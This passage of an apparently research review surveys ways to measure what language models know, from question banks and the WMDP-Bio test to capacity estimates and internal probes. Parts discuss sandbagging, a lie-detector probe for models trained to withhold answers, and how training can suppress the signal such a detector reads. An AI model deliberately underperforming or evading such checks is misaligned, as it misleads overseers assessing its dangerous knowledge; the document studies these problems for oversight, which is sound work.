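Longer reasoning added less. When Gemma-4-12B could write up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, its known share rose to 9.0% in Arabic and 11.7% in English. On a sample of 150,001 facts, changing the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from low to high made its reasoning about 20 times as long and raised its known share from 11.5% to 16.1% in Arabic and from 21.2% to 22.9% in English. These gains are probably overstated, because nearly half of the high-effort answers ran out of space before the model finished reasoning, and the researchers left out the facts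 for which this happened most.

Aijaz and colleagues also report that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts led to a wrong answer. Much of that follows from the definition, since a fact counts as unknown only if at least seven of its eight answers are wrong. A more interesting result is that two of the three reasoning models wrote about twice as much on unknown facts as on known ones. Reasoning helped far more in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, where the models had already stored most of the facts. Reasoning seems to help a model recall a name it has learned, and can do little otherwise.

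### Do different models lack the same facts?

To compare two models, Aijaz and colleagues use the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap is 0 if two sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For models from different families, the unknown sets overlapped by 0.75–0.91 and the known sets by only 0.16–0.61.

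However, two very large sets overlap a lot even by accident. If one model lacks a share a of the facts and another lacks a share b, and the two have nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap is about

ab / (a + b − ab)

In an invented example with 1,000 facts, two models each lack 800 of them. The example leaves out the weak label for simplicity.

| | By chance | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
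| Facts unknown to both | 640 | 750 |
| Facts known to only one | 320 | 100 |
| Facts known to both | 40 | 150 |
| Jaccard overlap, unknown sets | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Jaccard overlap, known sets | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The unknown sets overlap more than the known sets, but the difference between 0.88 and 0.60 comes entirely from the sizes of the sets. Compared with chance, there are 110 extra facts that both models lack and 110 extra facts that both know. These two numbers must be equal because the number of facts each model knows is fixed.

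In the real data, the overlap between unknown sets was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would give, and the overlap between known sets was 5 to 12 times. Relative to chance, then, the models share more of what they know than of what they don't. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge this, but base their claim on the absolute figures because those matter to someone who wants to reuse one model's results for another. The models also differ in what they know by more than random variation in their answers can explain. Gemma-4-12B's known sets from two separate runs overlapped at 0.87, while the highest overlap between any two families was 0.61.

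Results from one model partly carry over to another. A list of the facts that one model lacks was 76–99% correct as a list of what a model from another family lacks, but this was only 4 to 22 percentage points better than calling every fact unknown. Such a list is useful to a developer who wants to know when a chatbot should look something up. It's less useful to an overseer worried about misuse, who needs to find the few facts that a new model does know, because those vary much more from model to model.

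### One answer, or none

Collecting eight answers to every question takes a lot of computing. The whole study used about 9,950 hours on H100 chips, most of it for models that reason before they answer. Aijaz and colleagues therefore checked how much they could have learned from a single answer to each question.

One answer is nearly enough to identify unknown facts. When a model's single answer was wrong, the full set of eight gave the label "unknown" in 91–97% of cases, compared with 71–88% if every fact were labeled unknown without asking. One answer is much less reliable for known and weak facts, matching the full label for only 57–79% of them. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can never produce the label "weak". Four answers raised the match to 88–94%. The sensible plan is to ask every question once and repeat only those the model got right. For Gemma-4-12B, this would cut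 the work from about 39 hours on an eight-chip machine to about 7.

For three of the models, the researchers trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts whether a fact is known or unknown from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before it has produced a word. The AUC was 0.95 for Llama, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Predicting from the length of the question or the popularity of the article gave at most 0.60, so the probe had picked up more than those. But the test was easy because it left out weak facts and every unknown fact that the model had answered correctly even once, so the probe could be less accurate on the full bank.

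Aijaz and colleagues treat the probe as evidence that the unknown facts really are missing, and add that for 91–98% of these facts, none of the eight answers was right. Neither point rules out that some of the facts are hidden knowledge. The probe predicts whether the model will succeed, and doesn't look for the right answer inside it. They reply that a fact the model never produces is missing for any practical purpose. That is fair if the purpose is to stop a chatbot from making things up, but not if someone might retrain the model to produce the fact.

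### A test of dangerous biology

Overseers who want to know how much a model has learned about biological weapons usually test it with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the full set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which cost more than $200,000 to produce. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

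The questions are proxies because a public test that asked for dangerous information directly would also spread it. They cover knowledge that comes before that information, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. For example, one question asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something gene therapists also need to know. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

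Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they don't take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, since facts alone aren't enough to make it so.

They also checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. While writing the test, they had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after an attempt to remove their knowledge of the subject. This is encouraging, but the private questions were written the same way as the public ones. If the public questions contain clues that help a model guess, the private ones may too, and the scores would then agree because of the clues rather than what the models know.

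### Guessing without the question

The public questions contain such clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When they showed three language models the four options without the question, the models still chose correctly 50–55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions in the version they used. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

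O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter versions. The first, *Robust*, drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. In the second, *Verified Cloze*, the tester gives the model the question without the list of options, computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, and picks the most probable. This can't work for questions with options such as "Both A and C", so the researchers removed 197 questions, leaving 1,076.

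In the cloze version, the test corrects for length by using each answer's average log probability per token, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The short answer has the higher total log probability (−4.6 versus −6.9), but the long one has the higher average per token (−0.7 versus −2.3).

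These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 guessable | Robust | Verified Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own, unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Every model scores much lower on the cloze version than on the full test, and the ranking changes. Llama beats Tulu by about three points on the full test but trails it by about the same margin on the cloze version.

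The drop looks even larger after a standard correction for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

For the unfiltered model in the first row, k is 37% on the full test, 24% on Robust and 15% on Verified Cloze, so the share of the material the model appears to know depends heavily on the version of the test.

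This matters most when judging whether a model's knowledge of a subject is gone. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text scored 34–35% on Robust and no better than chance on Verified Cloze, although their 40–41% on the full test might suggest that they had kept a good part of the subject. Filtering might have removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology, so the researchers gave extra training on that format to one model trained on filtered text and one trained on unfiltered text. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

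The stricter versions may go too far. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines the reasoning that models wrote when they saw only the options. Some of it was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model chose the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. This trick failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. But models often used real knowledge, for instance to rule out false statements or work out the missing question. On school science questions that the models got right from the options alone, their guesses at the missing question matched the real one 83% of the time.

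One question that Robust leaves out shows how hard it is to tell knowledge from lucky guesses. It asks what a particular enzyme does when the influenza virus copies itself. Only one option correctly describes how the virus does this, so a model that knows some virology could pick it without seeing the question. That option is also the longest, so a model could also pick it just by its length. Dropping such questions probably removes some real knowledge along with the lucky guesses, and the true figure may lie between the score on Robust and the score on the full test.

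Repairing a test can also introduce new flaws. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice tests, though not WMDP-Bio. For one repaired test, a language model had written new options that were meant to be wrong, but some were implausible or even correct. The audit also found that models tend to score higher on questions that appear word for word online. WMDP-Bio has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its questions.

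Many researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses plain accuracy on WMDP-Bio to measure how much dangerous knowledge a method removes. A method can look better on that measure by making the model worse at multiple-choice tests, without removing any knowledge of biology.

### What the answers leave out

Even 791,060 facts cover only one part of one encyclopedia. WMDP-Bio covers its subject more deliberately, but its writers chose the questions and removed the most sensitive ones, which cover what an overseer most wants to know about. A score of 43% on 868 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin doesn't apply to the whole subject because the questions aren't a random sample of it.

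The wording of a question also affects the result. Petroni and colleagues noted that a different sentence could get a better or worse result for the same fact, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that varying the wording raised BERT's scores significantly. Aijaz and colleagues used one wording per language for each fact, so the model might have answered some of their unknown facts correctly under another wording. How often a model hedges can also depend on the language. Llama hedged at least once on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English, so a tester can't rely on "I don't know" as a sign of ignorance.

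Grading errors can be large relative to the knowledge a test finds. Aijaz and colleagues had other language models regrade a sample of answers from four of the five models. The grading program's error rate was 4.6% for Llama and 13.4% for gpt-oss-120B, and most of the errors were right answers marked wrong. The program most understated the knowledge of gpt-oss-120B, the least ignorant model in the study. It had accepted about 22% of that model's Arabic answers and 31% of its English ones, and the regrading suggests the true share was about eight points higher.

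Finally, a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that a test will then understate the harm the model could cause. A model that always avoided the right option would score well below the 25% expected from guessing, which would reveal the sandbagging. But if a model's score dropped only to the level of guessing, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, it would match the score of a model that had never learned the subject.

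## Estimating the knowledge that no question has reached

A question bank gives a lower bound on what a model knows. A list of the model's own statements, like the one Hu, Nguyen and colleagues compile in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, covers more but is also incomplete. Ecologists have a similar problem. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would catch in another two. Statisticians later used the approach developed for his question to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

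### Counting theorems like butterflies

Suppose that a model has named 1,000 theorems, with many repeats, and that 90 of those answers name a theorem that came up only once. The chance that its next answer will be new is about

90 / 1,000 = 9%

To see why, we can shuffle the 1,000 answers and look at the last one. It differs from all 999 before it only if its theorem appears nowhere else, which is true of 90 of the 1,000 answers. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this rule at Bletchley Park while breaking German ciphers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses it to estimate how many different meanings a language model's answers to one question could have.

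The 9% is a share of future answers and not a number of theorems. It could come from a hundred theorems that the model names now and then, or from ten thousand that it almost never names. To estimate the number, a statistician also needs to know how many theorems came up twice, three times and so on. Here is an invented set of counts for the same 1,000 answers:

| Times named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | More than 6 |
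|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of theorems | 90 | 40 | 22 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 27 |

Let n₁ be the number of theorems named once, n₂ the number named twice, and so on. If each theorem turns up at random at its own steady rate, then collecting t times as many answers again should produce this many new theorems:

t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

For another 1,000 answers (t = 1), the first six terms give 90 − 40 + 22 − 14 + 10 − 7 = 61. For another 100,000 (t = 100), the first three terms are 9,000, −400,000 and 22,000,000, and the formula is useless. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, therefore use a smoothed version, which keeps only the first k terms and shrinks the later ones:

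unseen(t) = sum over s from 1 to k of −(−t)^s × P(B ≥ s) × n_s

B is the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1). With k = 6 and t = 100, the six counts get weights of 5.8, −14.3, 19.0, −14.2, 5.7 and −0.9, and the estimate is 218 unseen theorems. The model has named 210, or 49% of the estimated total. Because the weights are large, small changes in the counts can change the estimate a lot. If 45 theorems instead of 40 had come up twice, the estimate would be 146.

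Li, Xin and colleagues asked nine models for 20 theorems at a time, 30,000 times each. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
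| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimate puts GPT-4o ahead because more of its theorems were rare.

The paper's main finding is that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. But the share was above 50% for theorems in seven of the nine models, and it ranged from 23% to 100% for human diseases. Many of the low figures come from other tasks. In one, the models wrote search queries for biomedical documents, and the researchers counted the subject keywords attached to the correct documents those queries found. In another, the models invented dream jobs, which have no right answers. The 20–50% range therefore loosely summarizes several different quantities, only some of which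 are knowledge in the weights.

The estimated totals are also doubtful. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 201 theorems and a Llama model with three billion parameters at 1,331, probably because some models repeat themselves more than others. When asked 1,000 times for a dream job, DeepSeek-V3 gave only seven different answers. A repetitive model produces few rare answers, so the formula gives a low estimate of what is left. The formula also estimates only what the same prompt would eventually bring out, and a different prompt can bring out more. When Li, Xin and colleagues gave clearer instructions and asked for more theorems at once, both the counts and the estimated totals rose.

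The researchers tested the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they extrapolated by at most three times the sample size, whereas the published totals extrapolate by 100 times. The researchers chose 100 partly because the estimates stopped growing at around 80. The formula makes the estimates level off whatever the model knows, because its weights settle at fixed values as t grows (for k = 6, these are 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1). The levelling off is therefore not evidence that a model has run out of theorems.

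### How much a parameter can hold

Another way to estimate a total is to work out how much a model of a given size could store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up biographies for this, because nobody knows exactly how much information a real encyclopedia contains. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. There are about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, so describing one person takes log₂(2.1 × 10^14) ≈ 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

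The models learned from ordinary English sentences, but the researchers counted only the loss on the words that carried a fact. A model got no credit for predicting the stock phrases around the name of a university. Models of many shapes, with between one million and 500 million parameters, could store about 2 bits per parameter. A model with seven billion parameters would then hold

7,000,000,000 × 2 = 14,000,000,000 bits

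or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

Real models probably hold less, because the 2-bit figure required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts that appeared 100 times. The researchers recovered most of the loss by putting a special marker in front of the useful text, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia.

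*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained models on strings of tokens picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. They define what a model has memorised as the space saved by using the model to compress the data. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, the token takes 1 bit to record instead of 11, so the model has stored the other 10. As the researchers added data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

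The strings contain no facts or grammar, so this measures raw storage. A model trained on biographies also has to learn how English sentences express a birthplace, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count the capacity this takes, which probably explains part of the difference. With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate what a model retains about a particular passage from the general patterns it has learned, since a model that can do arithmetic may answer a sum it has never seen. Their example of a modern model has eight billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have kept most of that text.

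Measurements from 2026 range still more widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) required perfect recall of random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets.

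| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters, in billions of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | about 1 | 7 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 | 14 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, recalled perfectly | 2.04–2.19 | 14–15 |
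| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | about 3.6 | 25 |

The last column assumes that results from small models carry over to a much larger one.

Basareh and colleagues also dispute the idea that storage grows in proportion to size. In their experiments, the width of the model (the length of its internal lists of numbers) only had to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, at about 14 bits per fact, or 700,000 bits in all. A model 19 numbers wide learned it perfectly. Its processing layer had 4,617 parameters, or 152 bits per parameter. But the model also needed a table with 19 numbers for every entity and relation, which added about 316,000 parameters and lowers the figure to 2.2 bits per parameter. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which parameters to count. The result also comes from models with a single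 layer and fewer than 50,000 facts, so it is weak evidence about whether a commercial model holds more than the older estimates suggest.

Even an exact total would not show what a model knows. Models A and B from the lighthouse example could have the same number of parameters and be equally full, but model B would be using the space for something other than lighthouses. The amounts that matter are also tiny. A 300-page handbook on growing a pathogen, at 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, takes 7.2 million bits, or 0.05% of 14 billion bits. Unlike Drexler's small learner, a model with seven billion parameters has room for almost any subject an overseer might want to exclude.

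### From obscure facts to a model's size

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters in their leading models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) uses the link between size and storage to try to estimate it from how many obscure facts each model knows. The facts are contingent in Drexler's sense. If a museum could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, specifying the right year takes about 9 bits of information, which reasoning can't supply.

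Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. A question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. For instance, a question belongs to the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

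Li then gave the test to 93 open models, whose sizes run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + b

The published estimates imply that b is about 0.242. Each tenfold increase in size raises the score by about 16 percentage points, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. A closed model that scores 72% should have about 10^((0.72 − 0.242) / 0.159) ≈ 1,000 billion parameters.

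To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the actual size, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% range spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The true uncertainty is greater because hardly any of the open models have more than a trillion parameters.

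The first version of the paper, in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main faults. The first was in the scoring. That version deducted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more, and so flattened the line relating score to size. A high score then corresponded to a much larger model. The second fault was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answer keys, often because two researchers shared a name. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, though Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust that figure either.

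Li accepted the criticism and replied that "it cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The figures above come from the revised paper, which leaves out 89 doubtful questions and no longer deducts points.

Refusals also distort the estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 only 51.1%. Based on the line above, the newer model would be about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions and the older model only 15%, so much of the gap probably reflects a change in willingness to answer. Li treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

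A comparison over time holds up better. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew no more of these facts than older ones of the same size, although scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month at a given size. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the finding about facts in several ways, and it held each time. Developers have learned to get more reasoning out of each parameter, but apparently not more obscure facts. A small new model may therefore reason as well as a large old one but know much less.

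### Which facts a model picks up

The same test gives some idea of which facts models store. Across 140 models, Li found that specialists in programming languages were recognised 44% of the time and specialists in computer architecture 18%, although the architecture specialists had slightly more citations on average. Citations and a related measure of a researcher's output explained only about 35% of the differences in recognition between individuals. Models more often recognised researchers who had a distinctive name or had made a widely used tool. Tutorials, course pages and software documentation repeat the name of a tool's author, while people may cite a paper often but write little else about it.

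For institutions and places, models answered questions about names more accurately than questions about dates, and the gap was widest for the best-known entities. Among entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of name questions correctly and 47% of year questions. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Relative to the entities' prominence, models did better than expected on the founding years of journals and worse than expected on those of towns.

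Li concludes that a model learns a fact if enough of its training text states that fact in a usable form. This fits the storage experiments, in which facts that appeared more often took up more of the model's capacity, but Li didn't count how often facts were mentioned in any training data. Li's evidence also consists mostly of facts about computer scientists and facts from Wikidata. A profile of what a model knows about virology would need its own obscure questions, written by people who know the subject well enough to check the answers.

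## Reading knowledge from internal states

Question banks, and estimates based on them, measure only the knowledge a model shows in its answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can also look for hidden knowledge in its internal states, usually with a probe. The reliability of the result depends on how they train and check the probe.

### Training and checking a probe

The internal state at one token and one layer is usually a list of a few thousand numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

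P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the internal state, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect questions with right and wrong answers, run each question and answer through the model, and save the internal state at the end of the answer. They then adjust w and b, without changing the model, until the probe gives right answers high probabilities and wrong ones low probabilities. Researchers normally train one probe per layer, pick the layer whose probe does best on a second set of questions, and test that probe on a third set.

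The separate test set is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few thousand training examples almost perfectly, even if the labels are random. Aijaz and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether a model knows the answer. To check for this problem, they shuffled the labels, and the AUC on new questions dropped from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

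A probe can pass that check and still be detecting something other than knowledge. For example, if the model tends to know the answers to short questions, the probe may have learned only to measure length. Length alone was a poor predictor, but the AUC for Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.89 to 0.83 when the researchers compared known and unknown questions of similar length, so length may have contributed a little.

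They also trained a probe on the numbers that go into the first layer, before the model has processed anything, and again got about 0.5. This doesn't prove that the probe doesn't depend on the wording, because it reads the last token before the answer. That token belongs to the chat format and is the same for every question, so at that stage nothing distinguishes the questions. Training a classifier on the words of the questions alone would be a better check. It would show, for instance, whether the probe had merely learned that models know more about football clubs than about poets.

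The choice of training examples matters just as much. If researchers sort a model's own answers into right and wrong, most of the right answers will come from questions on familiar material and most of the wrong ones from questions on unfamiliar material. The probe can then do well by detecting familiarity, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the probe in *Inside-Out* almost entirely on questions the model could answer. They used one right and one wrong answer to each of the 2,000 questions, so the probe could not separate them by familiarity with the question.

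### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

The *Inside-Out* questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each has one definite answer that is hard to guess. A capital city would be easier, since there are only about 200. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers, and had another language model grade them. The reference answer was missing for 64% of the questions, so they added it.

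They then scored every candidate in four ways. Two scores used the probability that the model would produce the answer, with and without a correction for length. For another, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of a yes. The last was the probe. These are Gemma's scores for the question about the Volvo B58 bus:

| Candidate | Producing it | Producing it, corrected for length | Judging it correct | Probe |
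|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. In the first column of scores, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so K is 3/8. When the model judges the answers, "Volvo Buses" beats three of the wrong ones and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a win. "Volvo" beats two, so K is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly. But K measures only the order, and all the probe's probabilities are below one half, so the probe would have rejected both right answers if it had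 been used as a yes-or-no test.

The average gap of 40% between internal and external scores is relative. If the best external score gave a K of 0.50, the probe would reach 0.70. The probe scored higher for all three models and all four kinds of question. The best external score was always the model's own judgement of the answer, which explains why the gap for Llama was only 14%. So anyone who already has a candidate answer can recover some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers by asking the model about that candidate.

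For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the right answer first on about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions. The share of all questions falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which also requires the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The probe also missed many right answers. The models' most likely answers were right 21% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 24%, and adding the right answer to the list where it was missing raised it to 32%. A perfect judge would have scored 44% on the original 1,000 answers, so for about a fifth of the questions, the model produced the right answer at least once but the probe picked a wrong one. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

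I would be less cautious about the 9% if the training examples had been more alike.

The probe was trained on right answers that were the model's first choices and wrong answers sampled at a setting that makes answers much more random and sometimes garbled. It may partly have learned to prefer tidy, complete names, and the right answers that the researchers added from a database were also tidy and complete. Pairing those names with other questions would test this. If the probe detects knowledge, a name should lose its advantage when it is the wrong answer.

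The study also covers only small models, with one wording per question, because collecting and grading so many answers is expensive.

### Withheld, removed or never learned

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that give wrong answers on purpose. The method comes from the Concealed Information Test, a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect several objects, including the real murder weapon, and looks for a stronger bodily response to the weapon. A suspect who doesn't know which weapon the killer used should respond to all the objects alike.

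In the version for language models, the tester shows the model a multiple-choice question and reads its internal state at the last token of each option. The test first needs some questions that the model is known to answer correctly. From these it computes a direction:

w = average of (state at the right option − average state at the wrong options)

On a new question, each option gets the score w·x, where x is the internal state at that option, and the highest score marks the option that the model recognises. In an invented example where each state has only two numbers, two known questions give differences of (2, 0) and (1, 2), so w is their average, (1.5, 1). For a question about the lighthouse at Tarn Hollow, the states are (2, 1) at Marrow, (0, 3) at Stevenson, (1, 1) at Lorne and (1, 0) at Pell. The scores are 4, 3, 2.5 and 1.5, so the test picks Marrow, even if the model has answered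 "Stevenson".

Dingeto ran the test on eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families after instructing them to answer wrongly. The test found the right option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, the rate was 28–40%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Ten known questions were enough to set the direction for Gemma 2 9B.

One of the controls tests whether a probe is using a shortcut. When a model answers dishonestly and there are only two options, a probe can find the right one by detecting which answer the model is about to give and choosing the other. One probe that did this scored 98.5%, but it fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, because the shortcut no longer worked. The recognition test passed the same check.

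The more ambitious claim is that the test can separate withheld knowledge from removed knowledge. These are some of the scores, as the share of questions on which the test picked the right option:

| Model | What researchers had done to it | Recognition | Recognition on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained it to withhold answers | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, two outside versions | Trained them to withhold answers | 93% and 90% | about 30% |
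| Gemma 2 9B | Removed knowledge of a subject | 39%, down from 85% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two outside versions | Removed knowledge of a subject | 36% and 38%, down from 85% | 35% |

The drop after removal was sometimes only partial. In two versions of another model, Zephyr 7B, recognition fell from 91% to 46% and 51%. The drop also sometimes extended beyond the chosen subject. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity from Gemma, recognition fell to 34% in cybersecurity and from 91% to 68% in biology.

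A model can score low on the test while the knowledge is still in its weights. One removal method scrambles the model's internal states on the chosen subject, and the test reads those states. Deeb and Roger recovered most deleted facts by retraining on other facts, which suggests that removal can leave much of the knowledge in place. Dingeto counts knowledge as removed if no prompt or password brings it back, and accepts that further training might. The test also can't distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge the model never had. After an attempt to erase Marrow's name, model A could score the same as model B, whose developers filtered lighthouses out of its training data. The amount of training each model needs to learn the name would still distinguish them.

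To check a released model when the tester may not know the right answers, Dingeto compares the option the model recognises with the one it gives. A large difference suggests that the model is withholding something. On one model trained to withhold answers, this internal detector separated withheld answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outward behaviour. On the two outside versions of Gemma, the internal detector scored 0.89 and 0.85, the outward one scored 0.85 and 0.86, and combining them did better than either. The internal detector needs a copy of the model from before the suspected change, which a developer will normally have but an outside tester may not.

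Some evidence suggests that the model uses the signal the test reads. Adding the recognition direction to Gemma's internal state at a wrong option made it choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But training can suppress this signal. When Dingeto trained a model to do so, measured recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, although the model could still answer. The test is therefore useful for checking a model that hasn't been trained against it, but much less useful if a developer or an attacker might have done so.

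### Questions in plain language

A probe answers one question, which its trainers must choose in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's internal states. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers run the examined model on some text, copy its internal states, rescale them, and add them to the oracle's states at a few placeholder tokens. They write an ordinary question next to the placeholders, such as what the secret word is.

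The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some required them to answer questions about instructions the examined model had received, some to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and others to supply the words just before or after the copied states. None of the examples came from a model fine-tuned to keep a secret, so the tests involved a task the oracles had not trained on.

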